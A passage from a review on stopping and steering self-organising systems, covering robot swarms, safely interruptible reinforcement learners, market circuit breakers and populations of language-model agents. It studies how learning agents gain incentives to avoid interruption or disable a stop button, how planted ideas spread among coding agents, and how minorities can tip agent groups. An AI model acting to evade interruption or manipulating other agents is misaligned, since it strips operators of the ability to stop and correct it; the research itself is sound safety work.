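Brown and colleagues varied the number of stakeholders from 10 to 100 and ρ from 0.1 to 1. The operator influenced the swarm for 200 seconds, after which it had 50 seconds to settle. Attracting stakeholders to a point could turn a flock into a ring if there were enough stakeholders and ρ was high enough. According to Kolling and colleagues, changing a ring into a flock was easier when the operator influenced the stakeholders' headings instead. In every trial, a program played the operator and gave a constant command. The trials therefore show that a swarm can be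 made to change formation in these ways, but they did not test whether a human operator could do it.

*Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, 2016), a later paper from the same group, describes a trade-off between how many agents a person influences and how long the influence has to last. Someone who controls every agent can change the pattern quickly, but controlling only one may take a long time or may never succeed.

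When a swarm is in a stable pattern, the operator can look away, since it will keep flocking or circling without further orders. But if the pattern is harmful, the same stability will return the swarm to it after a gentle correction.

Reversing an order may not reverse its effect. When Brown and colleagues gradually increased the radius within which agents match each other's direction, a ring became a flock. When they reduced the radius again, the flock persisted until the radius reached zero, and even then the agents circled in both directions instead of forming the original ring. An operator who tries a new setting to see what happens may therefore be unable to recover the swarm's earlier behaviour by restoring the old setting.

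### Orders that come too soon

A swarm sometimes does better if the operator waits before giving the next order. This is called *neglect benevolence*. An operator who sees a problem will usually want to act at once, which can delay the result or make it worse.

A small calculation shows how waiting can save time. Suppose that robots 10 metres apart are gathering at one point, and that their spacing shrinks at a rate of 10% of its current value per second. The operator now wants a spacing of 2 metres. After the new order, the gap between the actual and the wanted spacing shrinks at the same rate, and the robots have arrived when they are within 10 centimetres of it:

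| Time of the new order (s) | Spacing at that time (m) | Time of arrival (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 43.8 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 38.2 |
| 15.6 | 2.1 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 38.7 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 57.1 |

The robots slow down as they approach any target spacing. The old order has them aiming for a spacing of more than 2 metres, so they pass through 2 metres quickly, and the operator only has to stop them there. The best moment to give the new order is easy to miss, because giving it even a few seconds too early (less than six) loses most of the benefit.

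In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to give a new order. Sycara gives an example from this class in which robots move between formations in a room. The best time for the new order was 20.6 seconds in, so an operator who acted after 10 seconds was too early, and some deadlines could be met only by waiting.

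An early order can also break up the swarm. In another of Sycara's examples, an immediate order split the robots and only four reached the goal, but all of them arrived when the order came later. When a flock changes direction, some robots turn sooner than others. If the flock changes direction again before they have realigned, some may drift out of range of their neighbours.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 participants each guided 40 simulated robots around a square 100 metres wide with 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once. Participants could set a heading, order the robots to stop, or make them keep suitable distances from one another. Each robot's reading of the heading had a random error, which the robots corrected by averaging their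 headings with their neighbours'.

Every participant worked under three conditions. In the first, there was no delay. In the second, orders took 10 seconds to reach the robots and pictures took 10 seconds to come back, so the effect of an order appeared after 20 seconds. The third had the same delays, but the display also showed where each robot would be if it kept its heading and speed. The averages were:

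| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Heading orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity is zero when the swarm has split and generally rises with the number of neighbours each robot has in range. The delay made participants give fewer orders, and their swarms held together better, which supports the idea of neglect benevolence. But participants found the most targets when they gave the most orders. The harm from outdated pictures outweighed the benefit of the extra cohesion, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

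The survey by Kolling and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this experiment, cites such research as showing that people who gave frequent orders performed worse. The figures from this experiment support the weaker claim that frequent orders loosened the swarm but some participants did well anyway. Participants who often told the robots to keep their distances covered more ground but followed the intended heading less accurately, while those who rarely did so had the opposite result. The two groups found similar numbers of targets.

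The prediction seems to have helped. The number of targets found with it did not differ significantly from the number found without delay, although an experiment with 21 people could easily have missed a small difference. The display extended each robot's path in a straight line for up to 10 metres, which suits a flock on open ground better than one among obstacles.

### Whether people learn to wait

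In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had participants watch a swarm move towards one formation and choose when to send it to another. With practice, the participants learned to approximate the best time, and they did better when displays showed how the robots were reaching agreement. But they still tended to act too soon. Li, Nam and colleagues, in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, summarise the finding as responses that "almost always precede the optimal time".

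People can also learn to predict what a behaviour will do. In an experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, participants saw robots scattered among obstacles and predicted whether spreading out or gathering would cover more ground. Over 50 trials, the share of correct choices rose from about 60% to 80%. Guessing would have given 50%, so participants began with little insight, and after practice they still chose wrongly about one time in five.

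Software can calculate good timing, so one remedy is to let it advise the operator. Li and colleagues tested such an aid with 21 people, who planned a route for ten simulated robots by choosing a series of behaviours and how long each would last. Eleven of them had the option of entering just the durations and letting the program find the best behaviours. The aid did not significantly change the length of the routes or the time taken, and those who had it used it for only about a quarter of their plans. They rated the system slightly less usable than the others did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

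One reason was that the aid often appeared to make mistakes. If the durations were too short for the robots to reach the goal, the program got them as close as possible, even if this left an obstacle in their way. This was correct for the problem it had been set, but to the user the program seemed to have overlooked the obstacle. Participants who used the aid more often found shorter routes, but they had chosen to use it, so they may have been better at the task anyway.

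### What the operator needs to see

Delays and poor timing are harder to deal with when the operator cannot tell what the swarm is doing. In *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), participants who had to identify behaviours against background noise recognised gathering more easily than flocking or spreading out. An operator may therefore fail to notice that a swarm is slowly dispersing.

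Operators don't need to see every robot to predict what a swarm will do. Walker, Lewis and Sycara compared four displays in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (2016). Participants who saw only the swarm's average position and an ellipse around it predicted its future state as accurately as those who saw all the robots. Those who saw only a few leaders predicted it less accurately. Operators who direct a swarm through its leaders therefore need information about the rest.

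A summary is less useful for detecting unexpected problems. Two groups moving apart can have the same average position as one group spreading out, and the ellipse could look much the same. These experiments used familiar behaviours, so they could not test whether a summary would reveal a harmful pattern nobody had foreseen.

Explanations of a system's behaviour could help operators judge when to intervene, but more information does not always lead to better use of automation. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, cites research in which greater transparency increased people's trust in automated systems, and other research in which it made people rely on them less. Either effect can be desirable, because operators may overlook a failure if they trust a swarm too much, or keep interrupting behaviour that would have worked if they trust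 it too little.

There is better evidence for displays that show what a swarm is doing or will do next than for explanations of why. The predictive display and the displays of emerging agreement both seem to have helped. Li and colleagues' aid offered a plan without a reason. A brief message saying that the durations were too short might have prevented some of the distrust, but they did not test one.

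How much the operator should intervene also depends on the surroundings. In *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013) let participants either leave the robots to spread out by themselves or send them to particular points. In spaces with many obstacles and narrow passages, some human influence improved the search, but more than a certain amount made it worse. In another foraging experiment, simple autonomous swarms outperformed human operators in open spaces, but the operators adapted better to obstacles.

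Software could limit the damage from a badly judged order. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues studied how to combine an operator's input with the swarm's own behaviour so that the operator has enough control but the swarm can still tolerate faults. It is hard to restrain bad orders without also weakening good ones, such as an urgent correction that the robots cannot recognise as necessary. In *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Ashcraft (2019) built software to moderate the operator's influence. It seemed to work with a simulated operator but failed with real people.

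## Halting and overriding agents that adapt to interruption

When corrections fail, or there is no time to try them, an operator may need to stop the whole group. Cutting the power can stop a single machine, but in a group, any units that miss the command keep reacting to the ones that obeyed it. A warehouse robot that halts in an aisle becomes an obstacle, and the others crowd into the next aisle to get round it. In the factory design where robots treat a neighbour's silence as a failure, switching off one robot could make the others reorganise and take over the task the operator wanted to stop.

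Agents that learn or plan ahead add another difficulty, because stopping them can change how they behave the rest of the time. Agents that are interrupted repeatedly can learn habits that make them harder to interrupt again, whereas a badly timed order to a swarm spoils one manoeuvre.

### A robot that learns to avoid being stopped

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In one example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important and earns a bigger reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot loses the reward for those trips, which gives it an unintended reason to stay inside.

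The rewards from one of their proofs show how this happens. Suppose a robot in a storeroom can sort boxes for 0.9 points a step or go to the loading bay for 1 point. At the bay, it earns another point by bringing a load back. If the operator stops it there, it returns to the storeroom without earning that second point. The value of a point halves with each step the robot has to wait for it.

Without interruptions, going back and forth is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2 points in total. Sorting boxes for ever is worth 0.9 times that, or 1.8. If the operator stops the robot on half its visits to the bay, the average reward there falls to 0.5:

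| What the robot does | Value without stops | Value if stopped on half its visits |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going to the bay | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Stays in the storeroom | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The storeroom becomes the better choice once the operator stops the robot on more than 30% of its visits to the bay. The robot only has to learn that trips to the bay yield less reward than they used to. It doesn't need to know that there is an operator or what a stop button is. If it could disable the button, it would have the same incentive to do so.

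### Learning as if no one will interrupt again

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not stop it from eventually learning what would be best without them. After many interruptions, it should still act as if there will never be another. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats this as part of *corrigibility*, the wider problem of building an advanced agent that lets its makers correct their mistakes.

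Their approach is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not as an event in its surroundings. The designer specifies three things:

- an *initiation function*, which determines when an interruption should begin, for example when someone presses the button or the robot nears a cliff;
- an *interruption policy*, which the agent then follows, such as stepping back from the cliff or standing still;
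- a probability, θ, that the agent obeys once the interruption has been triggered.

Whether the agent is safely interruptible then depends on how it learns. A widely used method called *Q-learning* keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for each action a in each state s. After every step it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ is the discount on later rewards, which is 0.5 in the example. Because of the maximum, Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, whatever the agent does next. The best action at the loading bay is worth 2, so the trip is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. An operator who stops the robot at the bay does not change this estimate, and the robot keeps going there.

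A similar method, *Sarsa*, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If that action is often a forced return with no reward, the estimate for the trip drops below 1.8 and the robot learns to stay in the storeroom. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change, in which the update uses an action the agent would have chosen by itself, even if the operator has just made it do something else. Methods like Q-learning that can learn about one way of behaving while following another are called *off-policy*, and Sarsa is *on-policy*.

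Safe interruptibility has two drawbacks. If the stops continue, the Q-learning robot gets 1.67 points from its trips when it could have got 1.8 in the storeroom. The robot also cannot learn from the stops to avoid the bay, so if the bay really is dangerous, the operator has to keep pressing the button or change the rewards.

### The button has to fail sometimes

The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state again and again. A robot that always stops on entering the bay can never find out what it could do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions, and require only that θ rises towards 1 as it learns. Under one schedule they prove sufficient, the chance of ignoring the button in a given state can be 1/√n after n visits, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. A designer can reduce these figures by a constant factor, but not to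 zero.

Anyone who needs an emergency stop will find this hard to accept, since a robot is most likely to make a bad mistake early in training. The designer can make the button work every time, but the proof then no longer guarantees that the robot will learn the best behaviour. For most physical machines, a button that always works seems the better choice.

The result for Q-learning also assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from all the others, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct. They extend a weaker form of the guarantee to an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. They offer this as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. It shows that great ability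 doesn't rule out safe interruptibility, but not that any particular powerful system is safely interruptible. They leave open whether methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a table of values, can easily be made safely interruptible.

### Learning from someone else's interruptions

Giving every member of a group a safely interruptible learning method does not make the group safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each car earns rewards for driving fast and loses some for following too closely. The passenger in the front car sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but does not dare to brake when the rear car is very close. The rear car therefore learns to tailgate, because the penalty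 for doing so is smaller than the reward it would lose through delays. If the road becomes snowy and the front passenger needs to slow down, braking could cause a collision.

The rear car was never interrupted, but it learned from the interruptions of the car in front. As a result, the front car's brake became too dangerous to use, even though it still worked. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious passenger could exploit the same effect by braking in a pattern that teaches the other car bad habits.

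The single-agent definition does not carry over to groups, because the best behaviour for one agent depends on what the others do, and learning agents may never settle into a stable arrangement. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by the process of learning and not by its final result. It has two conditions:

1. The agents continue to try every action in every state, while the probability of obeying an interruption rises towards 1.
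2. Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of any particular update is the same whatever the probability of interruption.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single agent. Interruptions may still lead the agents into some states more often than others, and if the group could settle into several arrangements, interruptions may make one of them more likely.

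**Joint-action learners** meet both conditions if they use Q-learning and explore enough. Each agent sees what every other agent did and keeps a separate estimate for each combination of actions. In the rear car, such a learner would attribute the slow driving to the front car's braking and not to its own distance. However, the table of estimates can become very large. With ten robots and five actions each, every robot needs almost 9.8 million entries per state, compared with five if it considers only its own actions. The guarantee covers the agents' estimates but not every way of using them. If an agent chooses its actions by predicting what the others will do, interruptions to the others can influence it again.

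**Independent learners** record only their own actions, which requires less data but can mislead them. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a two-agent game, which can be pictured as two robots carrying a long shelf. They earn a point only if both choose the left door or both choose the right one. Robot B currently prefers the right door but chooses at random 20% of the time, so it goes left 10% of the time. Robot A therefore has a 10% chance of earning a point when it goes left. If an operator forces B to the right 90% of the time, that chance drops to 1%. A has no record of B's actions, so it lowers its estimate of the left door's value as though the door itself had changed.

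### Throwing away the interrupted steps

The remedy is to tell every agent, after each step, whether any agent was interrupted, and to have them all discard the step if so. In the remaining steps, B goes left 10% of the time, as it would without an operator. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent Q-learners have dynamic safe interruptibility if they do this and explore enough.

Orseau and Armstrong warned that removing interrupted experience can itself introduce a bias. El Mhamdi and colleagues agree, but their model excludes the harmful case by assuming that an interruption does not depend on the outcome of the discarded step. Real operators often step in because of an outcome. If a robot skids on one fast turn in five and the operator stops it whenever it skids, the log may mark exactly those turns as interrupted. After the agents discard them, the remaining data will contain no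 skids on fast turns.

Discarding experience also becomes wasteful in a large group. If each agent is interrupted independently in 5% of steps, ten agents can keep about 60% of their experience, but a hundred can keep only 0.6%. Every agent must also be informed of every interruption, which is difficult when agents are supposed to rely on local information.

The requirement that the button sometimes fail also becomes stricter with more agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that one sufficient schedule is for each of m agents to ignore the button with probability 1/n^(1/m), where n is the number of times the group has visited a state. With ten agents and 10,000 visits, each agent ignores the button about 40% of the time. They note that this schedule covers the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and that practical systems could lower the probability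 faster.

The theorems of El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that every agent sees the system's complete state and stores its estimates in a table. Systems with many possible states usually use neural networks instead, and the researchers warn that these networks may learn too much from the states that interruptions lead to. Few real swarms would satisfy the assumptions, so the theorems are best read as explaining how interruptions mislead a group.

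### Five seconds in May 2010

Financial markets provide evidence from outside the laboratory about halting self-organising systems. Market prices emerge from many separate decisions, and for decades exchanges have used *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading when prices move by a set amount. Researchers have since proposed circuit breakers for AI agents.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Much of the selling was in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official investigation, reports that one trader sold about 35,000 contracts in those 13 minutes. At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The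 selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), CME Group said the contract reopened at 1056.75 and reached 1097 within three minutes, a rise of almost 4%.

A pause this short can matter because some selling is automatic. A *stop-loss order* is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one, which is the same positive feedback that builds an ant trail. FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee* explains that CME designed the pause to interrupt this chain of sales.

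The timing suggests that the pause helped, although buyers might have returned anyway. The large seller's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the seller stopping. CME Group testified that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause, while the share market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling steeply. This comes closest to a comparison with an unpaused market, but the testimony is from the company that built the safeguard.

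The pause did not end the trouble everywhere. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. At about the same time, buyers began to leave the market for individual shares, some of which traded for as little as one cent. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a joint committee advising the regulators later concluded that the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short if major news were driving the fall.

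### Four days in January 2016

China introduced a much longer halt at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved by 5% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7% (Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies [BOFIT], 2016).

Both halts were triggered on the first trading day, 4 January. The index was down 5% at 1:13 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and Xu (2016), in *A股熔断 三大信号牵动后市*, reports that the fall reached 7% in less than six minutes. The next morning, in a statement reprinted by *Science and Technology Daily*, the regulator argued that the rule had given investors some time to cool off and that the market would need to get used to it.

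On 7 January it took even less time. Tang (2016) reports that the index reached the first limit at about 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened, and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. The official notice passed on by HKEX, the Hong Kong exchange, gives 9:58 as the end of trading for the day. That evening the exchanges suspended the rule, effective the next morning.

According to Kankanews, the regulator's spokesperson said the breaker was suspended because it had shown a *magnet effect*, in which some investors traded early as the index approached a limit and so drove it there faster. But the regulator denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump, according to *China suspends market circuit breaker mechanism after stock market rout*. Investors had other reasons to sell, since a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire and the currency was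 under pressure.

### The case for and against the magnet effect

Suppose an investor needs cash this week and the index is down 6.5%. If it reaches 7%, the investor cannot sell until tomorrow, perhaps at a much lower price. Selling at once is safer, but it pushes the index closer to 7%, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. Unlike the robot at the loading bay, investors can learn this by reading the rule, without experiencing a halt.

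Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, using a mathematical model of a market. In their model, prices swing more widely as they approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely, and trading surges. They report that market data support these predictions. The overall effect of circuit breakers on investors in the model can be negative or positive.

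An earlier study, *The Applicability of Chinese Circuit Breaker*, had instead found no magnet effect in China's daily price limits for individual shares, using detailed trading data from 2015. It recommended a circuit breaker for falling markets. But a limit on one share's price still lets investors sell other shares, which a market-wide halt prevents. The study also found that a falling index strengthened the pull of the limits, which should have been a reason for caution.

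The most detailed evidence against the magnet effect comes from the United States, where trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, again if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The index reached the 7% limit on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of stock exchanges and trading firms reviewed these halts in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Prices continued to fall after each halt, but the index never reached the 13% limit, and on another day it fell 6.07% without reaching 7%. The group concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%.

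That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the magnet effect concerns the approach to a limit, and on 16 March the market crossed the limit one second after opening. On two of the other days it did so within six minutes. Prices slid gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours, which gave investors plenty of time to see a halt coming. The 20% limit most resembles China's 7% limit, because both end trading for the day, but it is untested and the group drew no conclusion about it.

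The US had also tried something close to China's rule. Its breakers of 1997 were set in index points, which by that October amounted to falls of about 4.5% and 7.2%:

| Episode | First halt | Next limit | Result of reaching it | Trading time before the market reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5%, 30 minutes | 7.2% | Closed for the day | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | 7% | Closed for the day | Under 6 minutes |
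| China, 7 January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | 7% | Closed for the day | About 2 minutes |
| US, four days in March 2020 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13% | A second 15-minute halt | Never reached |

After 1997, US officials and exchanges decided that the limits had been too low. The Working Group adds that the closeness of the limits, and the threat of closing for the day, may have increased the selling. Analysts criticised China's limits on the same grounds. These few episodes from different markets fit the idea that people rush to trade when the next limit is near and will lock them out for a long time, but they cannot prove it. If so, the magnet effect depends on the design of the halt, and studies of different halts can reach different results and all be correct.

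### When stopping is the danger

An unplanned halt can be worse than a rehearsed one. On 28 November 2025, a cooling fault at a data centre abruptly stopped much of CME's trading, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *CME outage freezes global futures trading after a data centre cooling malfunction*. In the first hour of daytime trading afterwards, corn futures prices moved just over five times as much as usual, based on a comparison with the ten previous trading days in Oklahoma Farm Report's *What Happened When the CME Went Down* (2025). The outage may not explain all of this movement, because many traders are away on the day after Thanksgiving.

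In March 2020, by contrast, prices settled fairly quickly once trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The exchanges had prepared for the halts, and they opened a conference call before the index reached the limit. During the halt, most of them let traders cancel old orders and submit new ones, which waited in a queue. Trading then restarted with an auction, which matches the accumulated orders at a single price, so the first seller could not set the price for everyone.

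Even so, trading did not stop everywhere at once. CME had to halt its share-index futures manually, about a minute late each time, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts. In China, Tang reports, the index had fallen by 5.38% and 7.21% by the time the last trades went through on 7 January, because the exchanges needed time to calculate the index and stop their systems. The Working Group recommended that more firms take part in regular tests.

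A late or partial stop can make machines collide. Suppose robots drive in convoy at 2 metres per second, with equally good brakes, and each needs half a second to react when the one ahead slows down. If the operator stops only the leader, every gap shrinks by 1 metre, and robots that were driving closer than that will collide. If all of them receive the command at the same moment, the gaps stay the same. But a robot that misses the broadcast has to rely on its sensors, so the convoy still needs gaps of at least 1 metre.

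The operator also needs a safe resting state to send the units to. Standing still suits the robots in the factory cell, but a drone that cuts its motors will fall, and one that hovers will run out of power. The units must be able to reach the resting state from where they are without endangering their neighbours, and stay in it without further control until someone restarts them. In Schmeck's terms, the state must at least lie in the survival space. Different situations may call for different resting states, so a single stop button may not be enough.

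Reaching such a state often takes preparation, which conflicts with safe interruptibility. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that someone switches off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. Its owner wants it to put down whatever it is carrying beforehand, but not to resist being switched off. To prepare for a stop, the robot has to expect it, and expecting to be stopped leads robots to avoid the loading bay and investors to sell early. Orseau and Armstrong suspect that scheduled stops need a completely different solution.

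For sudden stops, designers can avoid some of the conflict by building the preparation into the interruption policy. The robot does not need to know that a stop is coming if it is programmed to respond to the button by lowering its load, moving out of the aisle and then stopping. An exchange cannot program its traders this way, so it can only make a halt less costly for them, for instance by keeping it short and announcing when trading will resume.

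## Group behaviour and intervention in populations of language-model agents

Developers who build groups of agents on large language models cannot write the agents' decisions for them, just as a stock exchange cannot write its traders' decisions. A *large language model* is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and an agent is a model that carries out a task, often with tools such as a web browser. The developer writes a *prompt*, the text that tells the agent what to do, but the agent's training also affects how it responds. Nobody can simply read off an agent's local rules, so researchers mostly find them by running the model and recording what it does.

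### A convention that nobody chose

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language-model agents would organise themselves. At each step of a game, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent received a record of its own last five meetings. Nobody told the agents that they belonged to a larger group, so they had no reason to seek agreement beyond their current partner.

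With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by about the 15th round. Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Individual preference explains part of this, since agents offered the whole alphabet overwhelmingly chose A. But a group could also develop a bias that its members did not start with. In a game with only the letters Q and M, agents built on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time at their first meeting and 48.7% at their second. Both rates are statistically indistinguishable from an even split. At the third meeting, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

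This happened because the model treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents with some experience therefore favoured M, so their partners met M more often and the preference grew. An engineer who tested only the agents' first choices would not have detected this bias.

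In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that interaction can amplify, create or override individual biases, and that the outcome does not change in proportion to the number of agents. As with the termites, a test on a small group may not predict how a large one will behave.

### Steering through a committed minority

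The operator of a robot swarm can drive a few leaders and let the others follow. The closest equivalent for language-model agents is a *committed minority*, a set of agents that always use the same letter whatever the others do. Flint Ashery and colleagues added such agents to groups that had long agreed on a different letter. The whole group switched when the committed agents exceeded a critical share, which ranged from 2% (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

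De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, offer a theory of when a group can get stuck. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. One agent at a time learned what all the others currently supported and then chose between the two opinions. The probability of choosing the first closely followed one formula for almost all models and pairs:

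P(m) = ½ · {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m runs from −1, when every agent supports the second opinion, to 1, when every agent supports the first. β is the strength of the majority's influence, h is the model's own bias, and tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

Suppose that β is 2 and h is 0.2, a mild preference for the first opinion. In an evenly split group, each agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time, so the group moves towards it. But if 90% of the group already supports the second opinion, an agent picks the first only 8% of the time. That is less than the 10% who support it now, so the second opinion keeps its majority. If h is 0.3, an agent picks the first opinion 12% of the time, and the group gradually returns to it. With β at 2, the group returns only if h is above about 0.27.

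With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. A group stuck in a bad pattern stays in it even after the cause is removed. In one test, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones, and the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents were withdrawn. On another question, renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

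De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state "collective misalignment", meaning only that the group holds a view it would not have reached from an even split. That view could be the better one. Their agents also saw everyone's opinion and had no memory, which probably made them conform more readily than agents in a working team would.

An intervention can also leave a group with a convention that nobody wanted. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical minority, the share of agents needed to change a group's convention, for every pair among eight emotion words. In groups using a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could move the group from "sadness" to "joy", but moving it back took more than 63%. With a Qwen model, moving a group directly from "sadness" to "fear" took 17% of the agents, but 14% were enough if they first promoted "surprise" for a short time.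 If they switched to "fear" too early, the group stayed with "sadness", and if they switched too late, it settled on "surprise".

Workable detours of this kind existed for fewer than one in five transitions. Withdrawing the committed agents early carried a similar risk, because an unintended third word took over in 3–13% of cases. Operators of robot swarms face the same timing problem, but they can watch the robots move.

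Flint and colleagues suggest that defenders could use a detour to lead a group out of a harmful convention. They did not test this, and an attacker could use the same detours. Their figures for large groups come from a mathematical model based on the measured choices of four fairly small language models, with every agent in a group using the same language model.

### Changing the prompt

Developers can influence all the agents at once by rewriting the prompt. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested this with a guessing game. Ten agents each named a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size or each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten raise their guesses by 5, the total rises by 50 and overshoots the target, so the agents need to respond differently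 from one another.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents on a guessing task under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, and the second also gave each agent a persona with an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Agents with personas developed more stable differences in how they guessed. The guesses of three agents taken together reliably helped to predict the group's next error only under the third prompt. This indicates that the behaviour of agents given that prompt had become coordinated.

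But this coordination did not make the GPT-4.1 groups significantly more likely to find the number. Groups did better only when their members both complemented one another and worked toward the same goal. Several other capable models did succeed more often with the longer prompts. Some agents built on Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to respond to the group's feedback.

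These measurements would be hard to use in a live control loop. On one of Riedl's main tests, only about 3.5% of individual groups showed a statistically significant result. The evidence for emergence came from pooling hundreds of groups, so an observer watching a single group could not rely on that test.

Prompts that assign roles may achieve even less. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Some groups were prompted to form teams, some to work in teams with prescribed roles, and some to work under one agent as chief executive. The games were all bad, and the prompts made little difference. The choice of model mattered more. Agents using two older models made conflicting code changes and then abandoned many of them. Most newer models avoided conflict by sharing hardly any files. Only Sonnet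 5 shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

A prompt aimed at one specific danger worked much better. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that make the agents that adopt them pass them on. They planted such an idea in one of six agents sharing a coding project. The idea could spread to the other agents and divert them from their task, although harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones and the most advanced models were mostly less susceptible. A brief warning in their prompts made the agents almost immune. But like a formal limit, a warning can only cover dangers that someone has foreseen.

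Giving a few agents an extra instruction meant to change the whole group's behaviour can fail. In an experiment reported in *Alignment Backfire* (2026), two of ten agents received such an instruction. The other eight did not follow them, and the two scored far worse than the rest on the study's measure of pathological behaviour.

### Cutting links and clearing memory

Changing who can communicate with whom is another channel that Richter and Schmeck describe for self-organising systems. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the idea on. However, the researchers developed those ideas in groups where every agent could reach every other, and ideas adapted to the sparser network might have spread further.

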